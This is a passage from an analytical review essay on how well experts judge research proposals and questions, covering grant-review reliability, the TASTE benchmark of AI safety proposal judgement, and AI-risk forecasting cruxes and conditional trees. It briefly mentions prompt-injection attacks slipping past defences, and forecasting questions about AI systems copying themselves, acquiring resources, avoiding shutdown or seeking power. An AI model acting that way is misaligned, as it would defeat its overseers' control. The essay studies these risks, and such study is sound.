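Low reliability comes mostly from random error, which averaging reviewers' scores reduces, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that reviewers share. In a 2016 study, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues looked for such biases by running a grant competition at a leading research university. They assigned reviewers to proposals at random, creating 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. In most competitions, the agency picks reviewers for each proposal, so a low score might reflect either the proposal or the kind of reviewer chosen for it.

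Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own area of expertise. Boudreau and colleagues argued that the second pattern didn't fit a self-interested attempt to hold back competitors. Specialists may see more of what could go wrong.

This complicates Polanyi's claim that scientists can judge work in neighbouring areas. Experts in a proposal's own field may know more and still be too harsh, so a proposal could do better simply because its reviewers work in more distant fields. We also don't know whether the low scores for novel proposals were mistaken, since new ideas often fail and the study compared scores with one another, not with results. Li and Agha's findings are somewhat reassuring, because the grants NIH scored best produced the most highly cited papers, but their study included only grants that reviewers had approved.

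An alignment funder could reduce the problem by mixing specialists with outsiders and comparing each score with that reviewer's other scores. Correcting a shared dislike of novelty is harder, because adding points for novelty would help bad new ideas as well as good ones, and nobody knows how many points to add.

### Drawing lots

If panels can't rank the best proposals accurately, a funder could draw lots among them. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the top 20% and that NIH then choose within that group at random or according to its priorities. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, Pier and her co-authors also recommended removing the weaker proposals and drawing lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council was using a lottery for its Explorer Grants by 2015, and the Swiss National Science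 Foundation has since allowed panels to draw lots when they can't separate proposals near the funding line.

These partial lotteries still rely on experts to reject weak proposals, and there is some evidence that experts are better at this than at choosing among strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund poorer applications 81% to 82% of the time, but agreed on the top ones only 33% to 35% of the time. Part of this difference arises because few ratings of the poorer applications were near the study's funding threshold. But any funder has to use some threshold, and reviewers will usually agree least about applications near it.

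A funder can use a lottery and still think the remaining proposals may differ enormously in what they will achieve, as the NIH grants did. It accepts only that its reviewers can't identify the differences well enough to justify the cost and apparent precision of a ranking.

Suppose NIH could fund only half of the applications in its top 20%. If it chose them by score rather than at random, their scores would be about five percentile points better on average, which on Li and Agha's estimates would bring roughly 8% more citations. That gain is worth having if the agency has already paid for the reviews and cares about citations. It is less attractive if the reviewers undervalue novel work, or if applicants spend months polishing proposals to gain a few points.

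### Lists of important questions

Conservation scientists have tried to judge research questions without plans for answering them. In 2008, William Sutherland and colleagues gathered 2,291 questions from 761 people, then used voting and a two-day workshop to choose the 100 whose answers would most help conservation practice and policy.

Ten years later, Tommaso Jucker and colleagues revisited those 100 questions. They used a questionnaire to ask how relevant each one was, and counted review articles as a rough measure of how much work it had received. Some questions that respondents rated highly relevant had received little attention. Many of these were about freshwater ecosystems, how societies shape people's interactions with nature, or whether conservation measures work.

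The follow-up suggests that listing a question isn't enough to get people to work on it. It is weaker evidence about whether the workshop chose the right questions. Researchers may have neglected a valuable question because it was hard to answer or fund, and research on a question with dozens of review articles may still not have changed what anyone does. Nobody tracked the questions that the workshop rejected. A stronger test would track a random sample of those alongside the chosen 100, then ask conservation managers which answers had affected their decisions. Even then, some of the chosen questions might do better only because the list was well known.

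Alignment researchers could run this test more easily than a funding agency. They could collect questions before anyone writes a plan, publish only some of the highest-rated ones, and keep the rest of the ratings sealed for a few years. That would separate the effect of the experts' judgement from that of publicity, but it would also keep some good questions out of view.

### AI reviewers

Funders have been cautious about letting AI systems review proposals. In 2023 NIH prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation has piloted a more limited use, in the part of review on which people already agree most. Its algorithm flags immature biomedical proposals before they go to expert reviewers.

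An AI reviewer could easily look better than it is. A model trained to predict panels' average scores may match them more closely than any single human reviewer does, because it doesn't have one person's quirks. But it would also learn any biases the panels share, including any dislike of novel work. Ten copies of the same model would also be less informative than ten human reviewers, because the copies' errors wouldn't be independent.

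### What carries over to alignment

Of this evidence, the findings on reliability probably apply best to alignment, since they are similar across countries and fields. An alignment funder should expect two competent reviewers to disagree often, and should collect several independent scores before any discussion. It should also expect reviewers to be more useful for screening an open call, where quality varies widely, than for choosing between the best ideas of an experienced team.

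Findings about how well panels predict results are harder to apply to alignment. Li and Agha needed more than 100,000 grants to measure a modest relationship between review scores and results precisely, and biomedical research produces papers and patents that can be counted within a few years. Alignment has far fewer completed projects. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, reviewers may also share mistakes that later work doesn't expose, so a panel could predict which papers other researchers will admire but be bad at predicting which ones make AI systems safer.

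An agency such as NIH would have to spend millions to find out what its rejected proposals would have achieved. For small experiments, however, alignment researchers could cheaply test human reviewers on a set like Kanke's, in which an AI system attempts even the experiments ranked last. The results would cover only questions that an agent can answer quickly, so we would learn little about how well reviewers judge the long, uncertain projects for which funders most need good judgement.

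## Whether AI safety researchers agree on which proposals are good

Alignment has nothing like NIH's decades of review scores, so Baig and colleagues collected their own expert judgements for TASTE. They wanted a test for AI models, but first had to find out whether human researchers agree enough for their judgements to serve as the correct answers.

### How the test works

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, which runs four-month projects in empirical safety research. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read each proposal and inferred questions that might have prompted it. Baig and colleagues then added some questions and dropped any that were too vague or revealed the original idea, leaving 45.

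One of the 45 comes from an imagined team that tests its defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The defences score well on the team's benchmarks, but after deployment, new attacks very unlike those in the test set get through. The team asks what research would help.

Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question. AI graders and a supervised AI agent cut each set to three, partly by favouring proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Opus 4.6 then rewrote the remaining proposals in a common format of 200 to 250 words, with a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach. This produced 135 proposals.

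Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Working alone, each researcher scored the question's three proposals from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

The two pairs didn't talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's verdicts with those of two people who hadn't heard that researcher's discussion. This matters because discussion in NIH's mock panels increased agreement within panels but not between them.

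### How often the researchers agreed

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by taking two proposals for the same question, noting which one a researcher had scored higher, and counting how often the two researchers in the other pair preferred the same one. They ignored ties.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
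| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion and confidence ratings together raised agreement from 53% to 68%, but discussion alone didn't raise it. Talking to a colleague may have helped researchers learn which of their verdicts to trust. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, so the discussion probably added something beyond averaging.

The 68% figure is based on only 58 comparisons. Even if these were independent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 80%. One researcher supplied 30 of the comparisons and agreed with the other researchers 62% of the time, barely more than the 59% before discussion.

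For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence verdicts after discussion. They also compared proposals for different questions, since the same researcher had scored both on the same scale. This gave about 980 pairs with unequal scores, and they kept the 166 whose overall scores differed by at least two points. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

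Requiring a large gap between two proposals' scores raises agreement even if nobody becomes a better judge. When a researcher scores two proposals 3 and 2, a small error could have reversed their order. When the scores are 4 and 1, only a large error could have reversed it, so a second researcher is more likely to agree.

The researchers' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.94. By a rough calculation that assumes scores follow a bell curve, two researchers who agree on 64% of ordinary pairs should agree on about 76% of the pairs that one of them scored two points apart. For strong-confidence verdicts on proposals for different questions, agreement rose from 64% to 79%, so selection can explain most of the rise. If the researchers agreed on only 53% of ordinary pairs, the same selection would raise agreement to just 56%.

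When the two proposals in a pair came from different questions, often no outside researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore randomly picked one of the two outside researchers who had scored each proposal, and checked whether the preferred proposal got the higher score. It did in 77% of the 85 pairs where the scores differed. This method probably understates agreement a little, because a harsh reviewer may have scored the better proposal and a lenient one the worse. Among pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but that covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

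The 77% figure also depends on which pairs they dropped to enforce the limit of ten. Dropping different pairs at random gave results from 70% to 82%. Without the four most frequent proposals, agreement on the remaining 52 pairs was about 70%.

All these figures cover only pairs where at least one researcher had a strong and confident preference. A laboratory choosing its next project can't skip the comparisons its staff find difficult, so it should expect agreement closer to the 53% measured without that filter, which is no better than the agreement among grant reviewers.

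Researchers may agree more when quality varies more. For *InsightPro* (2026), a study of AI systems that generate research ideas, three experts scored 72 ideas from six systems across twelve fields. Their scores correlated at 0.57 on average, which would mean that two experts prefer the same idea in about 69% of random pairs if scores follow a bell curve. The six systems differed in quality, but nobody rewrote their ideas into a common format, so the experts may have been responding partly to presentation. In TASTE, the three proposals for each question had all been selected from 80 and had the same layout. Such selection lowers agreement even among careful reviewers, as with the 25 NIH applications that had all won funding.

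### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Fable 5, summarise each disagreement and assign it one main cause. Fable 5 also derived the categories, so the shares are approximate.

| Main cause | Share of 129 disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
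| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Suppose two researchers compare two proposals for the team with the prompt-injection problem. The first would measure how far the defences' scores fall on attacks that people invented after the benchmark came out. The second would train a model to invent attacks unlike any in the benchmark. One researcher might prefer the first proposal because they missed the word "unlike" and think the second recycles old attacks. More careful reading should resolve that kind of disagreement. Misreading, confusing text and uncertainty about the task account for 28% of the disagreements, and not knowing about earlier work accounts for another 9%.

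Or the researchers might understand both proposals and disagree about whether attacks invented by a model would resemble those real attackers use. This is partly a disagreement about what the research would find. Someone who expects the invented attacks to be unrealistic will think the second project is a waste of four months. Differing expectations were the largest cause of disagreement, so in practice the researchers' judgments of the proposals depended on the answers they expected.

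Two researchers might also agree on all the facts and still disagree, without either being mistaken, because one prefers a quick and useful measurement and the other prefers a riskier, more original project. In one recorded discussion, a researcher favoured a simple first check on whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, while another thought the idea lacked novelty, and both kept their rankings. More time wouldn't necessarily resolve such a disagreement, but a funder could reduce it by telling reviewers how much weight to give novelty.

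People can agree much more when they judge something narrower. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, rated critiques of positions in philosophy, AI safety and other subjects with no known correct answers to check against. Up to six raters scored 52 critiques separately, then discussed them in meetings for seven to eight hours. By the end, only three large disagreements remained. The others had shrunk, mostly to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on its conclusion.

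This suggests that researchers might agree more on why a proposal is good or bad than on which proposal to choose. But Cooper and colleagues measured final agreement among people who had talked to one another, which is much easier to reach than agreement between separate groups. Their meetings also took about nine minutes per critique, compared with about four minutes of discussion per proposal in TASTE.

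### How the AI models did

Baig and colleagues tested nineteen models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Each model received the instructions given to the human researchers and predicted which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. Fable 5 was the most accurate at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Opus 5 scored 51%, the three GPT-5.6 models each scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%.

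With 92 independent pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points. If nineteen models guessed independently at random, the best would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score alone is therefore weak evidence that it can judge proposals. The wording of the task also affects scores. When Opus 5 gave its own opinion instead of predicting a researcher's, its score rose from 51% to 62%.

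The effect of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, provides somewhat better evidence for Fable 5. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% on a harder version in which the model scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved on both versions.

Showing the models examples of the researchers' past scores and comments had mixed effects. Kimi K3 reached 66% with both the examples and the instructions, but Opus 5 did worse with examples than without them. The models' written reasons suggest that they often looked for simple patterns in the examples, such as which techniques a given researcher liked.

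Baig and colleagues found two biases. One was that some models' predictions depended heavily on which proposal came first. Swapping the order changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated probability by 24 percentage points on average, compared with four points for Fable 5. The scores average over both orders, but models with a larger order bias still tended to be less accurate.

The other bias was to favour whichever proposal answered the motivating question more directly. Reviewers were told that all the proposals answered it well enough and that they should judge the ideas themselves. Even so, 42% of the models' explanations were based on this consideration when both proposals addressed the same question, compared with 5% when they addressed different ones. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs from different questions but only 31% of pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised five leading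 models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points on average, though there were only 18 such pairs and most of the scores were still no better than chance.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), a study of how people and AI develop research ideas together, found a related weakness in AI judges. When they ranked proposals for the same research question, they matched a human panel's ranking less well than individual human reviewers did. An AI judge could give scores close to the panel's average and still put the proposals in a different order. The best of those judges was GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

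The researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not, so the difference between 60% and 77% doesn't show that a model judges proposals worse than a researcher working alone. Before discussion, researchers with strong confidence and a two-point gap agreed with outsiders on only 59% of pairs from different questions. This suggests that the human advantage may depend on the discussion, though the comparison is loose because the models didn't judge the same pairs.

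The results are also several months old. In *InsightPro*, the scores given by a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, about the same as the correlation between experts. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.5 designed better experiments than human experts did, although someone else had chosen the problems.

### The question and the plan

The researchers gave each proposal a "high-level" score for its problem, research questions and deliverable, and a separate score for its approach. The high-level score is close to a score for the question. But the benchmark uses only the overall score, which researchers were meant to treat as roughly an average of the other two, and Baig and colleagues report agreement only on the overall score. A researcher could therefore have preferred a proposal mainly for its approach.

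Their data could show whether the two scores measure different things, because several people scored each proposal. If one researcher's high-level scores correlated at 0.3 with another's high-level scores but at only 0.1 with the other's approach scores, the two researchers would share a view of the idea that isn't just a general impression of the proposal. If both correlations were 0.3, the separate scores would add little. This would be a better test than NIH's correlation of 0.72 between significance and approach, which compares scores from the same reviewers. It would still be imperfect, since everyone read the whole proposal and was told in the instructions that the two scores usually go together.

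Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The experts in *InsightPro* agreed less about an idea's soundness than about any other quality, including its importance, but Hall and Myers's human graders didn't agree consistently about which questions were better.

In a further analysis of TASTE, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23), while their judgments of novelty correlated more strongly (0.36 to 0.51). The researchers also tended to prefer the proposal that the models considered less tractable. The models may be poor judges of importance, or the researchers' scores may have depended more on how novel an idea seemed than on how important it was. Asking the researchers to score importance and novelty separately would help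 distinguish these explanations.

Nobody scored the 45 motivating questions, so the researchers never had to decide whether, for example, studying the gap between prompt-injection benchmarks and real attacks is a better use of four months than studying a problem in supervising very capable models. Their scores for proposals on different questions are indirect evidence about that choice, but the proposals also differ in their plans and in how well Opus 4.6 wrote them.

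*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to that choice because it covers whole research areas. It surveyed 53 experts about 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Experts rated an area's importance by how far they agreed that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. This rating resembles the value of a perfect answer, because it assumes the problems are solved. They rated tractability by whether they thought an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

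The experts evidently judged importance and tractability separately. They rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable on the given budget, including work on getting models to reveal what they know. However, each area received only about five ratings, from people who had chosen to rate it and often worked on it. The top-ranked area, which covers how abilities emerge as models grow, had three importance ratings, all 5s. If one of those experts had given it a 4, it would have ranked third. With so few ratings, the survey is better evidence that experts can judge importance and tractability separately than that they agree on either.

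### How far to trust the researchers' verdicts

After filtering, the benchmark's 92 answers reflect the preferences of only six of the ten researchers. One researcher supplies 38 of the answers, and three supply 79. All ten came from a single fellowship programme or a single research centre, so their preferences may not be typical of the field.

Some of TASTE's reviewers had only six months' experience in AI safety, and reviewers sometimes judged proposals outside their own areas. Someone who believes experienced researchers can recognise good questions could fairly object that TASTE hardly tests that belief. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies match researchers to narrower areas of expertise. That should reduce disagreements caused by missing knowledge, but it may not reduce disagreement overall, since specialist reviewers at the Norwegian funders disagreed more than ordinary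 panel members did.

The researchers also worked quickly, with 90 minutes to judge fifteen proposals individually and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A mentor deciding what two fellows should do for four months would presumably take longer. Misreading caused 17% of the disagreements, so the 53% figure probably understates how well these researchers would agree if they had an afternoon for each proposal.

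Baig and colleagues had four of the ten researchers rate another 24 questions, with published papers as the starting point, and found much lower agreement. In another comparison, between AI-written proposals and paraphrased human ones, reviewers chose each about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the comparison provides very little evidence about which proposals were better.

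One model wrote every proposal in the benchmark, and most weren't very good. Only 14% of overall scores were a 4 or a 5, where a 4 meant an idea a research fellow might have on a good day. The test is therefore closer to screening submissions to an open call than to choosing among a strong team's best ideas.

Human-written proposals might not be easier to judge. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the selection process for Anthropic's fellowship without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. But the team entered only two proposals, picked from 40, so the result can't show how AI-written proposals compare with human ones in general.

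Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals as part of the study, so TASTE measures the reliability of the scores but not whether they predict how useful the research would be. The scoring scale may also have biased the scorers in the same direction. A 1 meant a typical AI-written idea and a 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced mentor in Anthropic's programme, so a useful project that no such mentor would think of might get a low score from everyone.

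Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE to check whether new training methods improve models' judgement of safety research. A laboratory that did this would select for models that share the ten researchers' preferences, including any mistaken expectations they have in common. If all ten wrongly believed that a technique would generalise to more capable models, they would agree about proposals that relied on it, and discussion would probably make them more confident. The researchers recorded scores and comments but no probabilities for what each project would find, so even if someone later completes the projects, it will be hard to tell whose expectations were accurate.

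## What forecasting has learned about writing informative, resolvable questions

In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner argued that good forecasters need good questioners. Tetlock's tournaments had shown that some people predict world events much better than others, but he and Gardner guessed that the strong forecasters are often not the best at thinking of questions. Their example of a good questioner was the columnist Thomas Friedman, whose own predictions were usually too vague to score.

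Forecasters already have good ways to score answers. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast for an event that occurred scores 0.09, and lower scores are better. Over many questions, these scores show whose forecasts were accurate.

But the scoring works only for questions with clear wording and a deadline, and those often aren't the questions people care about most. It matters enormously whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but if it does, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Whether Bulgaria would have at least eight new F-16 fighters by the end of 2025 was easy to check, but the answer would affect the decisions of few people outside Bulgaria. Tetlock and Gardner suggested asking several small questions that bear on a big one and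 can be answered soon, though someone still has to decide which small questions to ask.

### Looking for cruxes

One way to find useful small questions is to ask people who disagree what would change their minds. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes adversarial collaboration, in which scientists on opposite sides of a dispute design decisive tests together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, tried something similar for the risks of AI. No experiment could settle what will happen by 2100, so the participants looked for the strongest cruxes, mostly questions due to resolve by 2030.

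The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes two groups of eleven people. The concerned group were all experts, and the sceptical group had two experts and nine superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many of those who had changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

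The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on the project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues calculate that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair, with one person from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

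Most of the other strong cruxes mattered mainly to one group. Sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways, while concerned participants wanted to know how alignment research would go. Often-debated topics, such as AI's effects on the economy in the next few years, were weak cruxes for both groups. The question of whether their own peers would change their minds was very informative for both.

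Answering a single question can sometimes resolve a large disagreement, though the institute suggests this is unlikely, because people who could be brought much closer that way would already disagree less. Suppose two people agree that catastrophe has a 25% chance if some event happens by 2030 and no chance if it doesn't, but one thinks the event is 96% likely and the other 4%. Their forecasts of catastrophe are 24% and 1%, and they would agree once they knew whether the event had happened.

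The institute's participants disagreed mostly about the longer term, so a question that resolves by 2030 can't do much to settle their disagreement. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

Discussion also did little to bring the two sides together in an earlier tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters discussed such risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side changed the other's views much. Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations report somewhat more change. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that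 it was complicated. Some of them could run studies together, which showed when each side's intuition held.

Careful wording doesn't remove every ambiguity. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found some of the project's criteria unclear and very unequal in difficulty. The commenter couldn't tell whether an AI system only needed copies that could restart one another or had to break into secured computing clusters, a task that would take a team of human engineers.

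### Conditional trees

The institute then tried a more systematic way of finding such questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (defined as the population falling below 5,000). They then thought of events that could happen by a nearer date, usually 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would raise this probability the most. They chose the best one and gave their forecast of extinction if it happened. They repeated this for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070.

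The result is a *conditional tree*, a chain of events leading to the final outcome. It contains conditional forecasts, which are probabilities of one event if another does or does not happen. Some experts said the format made them think in new ways. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

A group that included the interviewers then turned the ideas into 75 questions, although it never finished wording some of them. One expert had imagined AI systems preventing many people from controlling their own lives in some area of administration, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do at least one of five things, such as keeping 1% of the population from reaching much of their money for a year or stopping 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

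People could check these thresholds, but the question no longer covers the inadequate response. A badly designed fraud filter would also count if it froze enough accounts for long enough, even if we learned little from it about the risk of extinction. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts over possible financial crime in 2019 and 2020, about one for every 85 people.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question. The researchers then made a shortlist and asked the same people to spend about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. The superforecasters gave careful judgements on 13 of the study's questions and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, websites where anyone can make forecasts.

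### How the score works

McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it measures how much a person expects an answer to change their belief, not how much it would improve a decision. Let *U* be the event that AI causes extinction by 2100 and *c* the event in the shorter-term question. The forecaster gives P(*U*), P(*c*) and P(*U* | *c*), which is the chance of extinction if *c* happens. The chance of extinction if *c* doesn't happen follows from these, because the two conditional forecasts must average out to the original one:

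P(*U* | not *c*) = [P(*U*) − P(*c*) × P(*U* | *c*)] / [1 − P(*c*)]

The next step is to measure how far each answer would move the forecast. The study uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a move from an old probability *q* to a new one *p*, it is:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log₂(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)]

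The score weights each possible move by its probability:

score = P(*c*) × D(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*))

Statisticians call this quantity the *mutual information* between *c* and *U*. It is zero if the answer would leave the forecast unchanged. Its highest possible value is the forecaster's whole uncertainty about *U*, known as the entropy:

maximum = −P(*U*) log₂ P(*U*) − P(not *U*) log₂ P(not *U*)

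For most comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues express the score as a percentage of this maximum. A question that settled whether AI would cause extinction would get 100%.

On the question about people losing control of their lives, for example, one superforecaster thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening. This person gave extinction a 0.1% chance and would raise that to 10% if the event happened.

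| Answer | Chance of this answer | New forecast of extinction | Size of the move (bits) | Chance × size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5% | 10% | 0.529 | 0.0026 |
| No | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The question scores about 0.0029 bits, which is 25% of the maximum of about 0.0114 bits for someone who starts at 0.1%. More than nine-tenths of the score comes from an answer to which this person gives a 1-in-200 chance.

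The percentage form also hides large differences in how uncertain people are. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower the forecast to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The expected information from this question is only about 5% of the maximum, but that is about 0.042 bits, nearly 15 times what the superforecaster expected.

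### What experts and forecasters valued

The superforecasters gave extinction an average probability of about 0.25%. The experts' average was about 17%. McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed these eleven experts, four to six of whom answered each question. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the maximum. The last two questions come from the forecasting sites.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
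|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel or similar by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
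| AI investment is high by 2070 but alignment looks hard and politicians neglect it | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AI system with broad, advanced abilities exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI system passes a demanding Turing test before 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

For the superforecasters, nine of the study's 13 questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the study's questions scored nine times higher on average (*p* = .025). Among later questions they scored eleven times higher, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (*p* = .10).

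Experts and superforecasters both found some questions about concrete harm informative, but only the experts put much weight on questions about whether alignment succeeds. The groups are too small to show why, and they differed in more than occupation. The experts were worried about AI and the superforecasters were not, so their starting beliefs may matter more than their occupations.

The experts also expected to learn much more from the later questions (5.9% of the maximum on average) than from those due by 2030 (0.63%). So they faced a tradeoff between how informative a question was and how soon it would resolve. The superforecasters saw little difference between the two sets.

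It is hard to guess what other people will find informative. Before the expert survey, colleagues who knew the experts' views well tried to predict which questions the experts would value. As a check, the survey included a question about AI systems buying goods without human help, drawn at random from those that both the colleagues and the superforecasters had ranked low. It came second among the experts' questions for 2030. A laboratory that wants questions its critics would find informative should probably ask the critics.

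Scores for separate questions can't be added up, because their answers may provide overlapping information. Seven superforecasters later considered all sixteen combinations of answers to four of their top questions. If all four bad events happened, their average forecast of extinction would be about 11 times higher, and if none did, it would fall to about a third of its original value.

### How much the ninefold difference shows

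People on forecasting sites choose questions they enjoy predicting, and nobody had written the popular ones to be informative about extinction. The ten popular questions included one about AI-made films and one about chess, both of which scored 0.00%. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a deliberate search for informative questions should beat popularity. A harder comparison would be with questions that the sites' own writers produced after being told to make them informative. The interviews took a lot of work, so an easier method could be a better choice even if its questions were somewhat worse.

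The researchers also chose most of the shortlisted questions because they looked promising, partly to the same superforecasters who later scored them. They drew two others at random from the low-ranked questions, and these scored 0.02% and 0.26%, much like the popular ones. Two questions are too few to settle whether selection mattered, and choosing the best of the 75 may have contributed at least as much as the interviews did.

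The averages also depend heavily on a few answers. Without the person in the worked example, the average for that question would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the average for all the study's questions due by 2030 would fall from about 1.2% to 0.8%. Because 0.8% is still more than six times the popular questions' average, one unusual answer doesn't explain the whole difference. But none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, so the ranking within the study's own set is much less reliable than the gap between the two sets.

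Repeating the judgements gave very different results. For questions due by 2030, each person's quick and careful scores had a correlation of only 0.03. The superforecaster whose answers gave 25% of the maximum had earlier given answers worth 1.8% for the same question. These differences are probably partly because people had only a minute for each quick judgement. For later questions, the correlation was 0.99, but one extreme answer dominated the top question's average in both rounds.

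The scores also rest on people's guesses about how they would react to events. These guesses are hard to make, and many participants at first gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their other answers. They are also hard to check, because nobody can score a forecast that assumes an event if the event doesn't happen. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction with and without four of the study's events. A larger crowd would make the averages more stable, but nobody could check those forecasts against an outcome until 2100.

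Whether an event raises or lowers a forecast can even depend on the details of the event. The experts would on average have nearly doubled their forecasts of extinction if AI systems had shut many people out of money or voting by 2030. In the adversarial collaboration, a concerned group that included many of the same people said that a series of deadly accidents would make them less worried, mostly because society might then take the danger seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the small samples or the different kinds of event could explain this difference. The score doesn't measure direction, so two people could both rate a question as very informative while expecting the answer to move their forecasts in opposite directions.

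A question can also score highly even if no answer to it would change a decision. Suppose two officials will each fund a safety programme if they think the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 1%. One thinks it is 20%, and expects the answer to her question to move her estimate to either 30% or 10% with equal probability. The other thinks it is 0.9%, and expects the answer to his question to move his estimate to either 1.1% or 0.7% with equal probability. Her question gets about 6.5% of the maximum score and his gets about 0.4%, but she would fund the programme after either answer, while he would fund it only if his estimate rose to 1.1%.

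The study gives reasonable evidence that asking people what would change their minds produces questions whose answers they later expect to change their minds. This helps someone who wants to understand a disagreement, but a funder choosing alignment research would also need to know which changes of mind would affect its plans.

### When the answers arrive

Most of the study's near-term questions are due to resolve in 2030, though some can resolve "yes" sooner. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again, starting in 2030, to see whether they update as they said they would.

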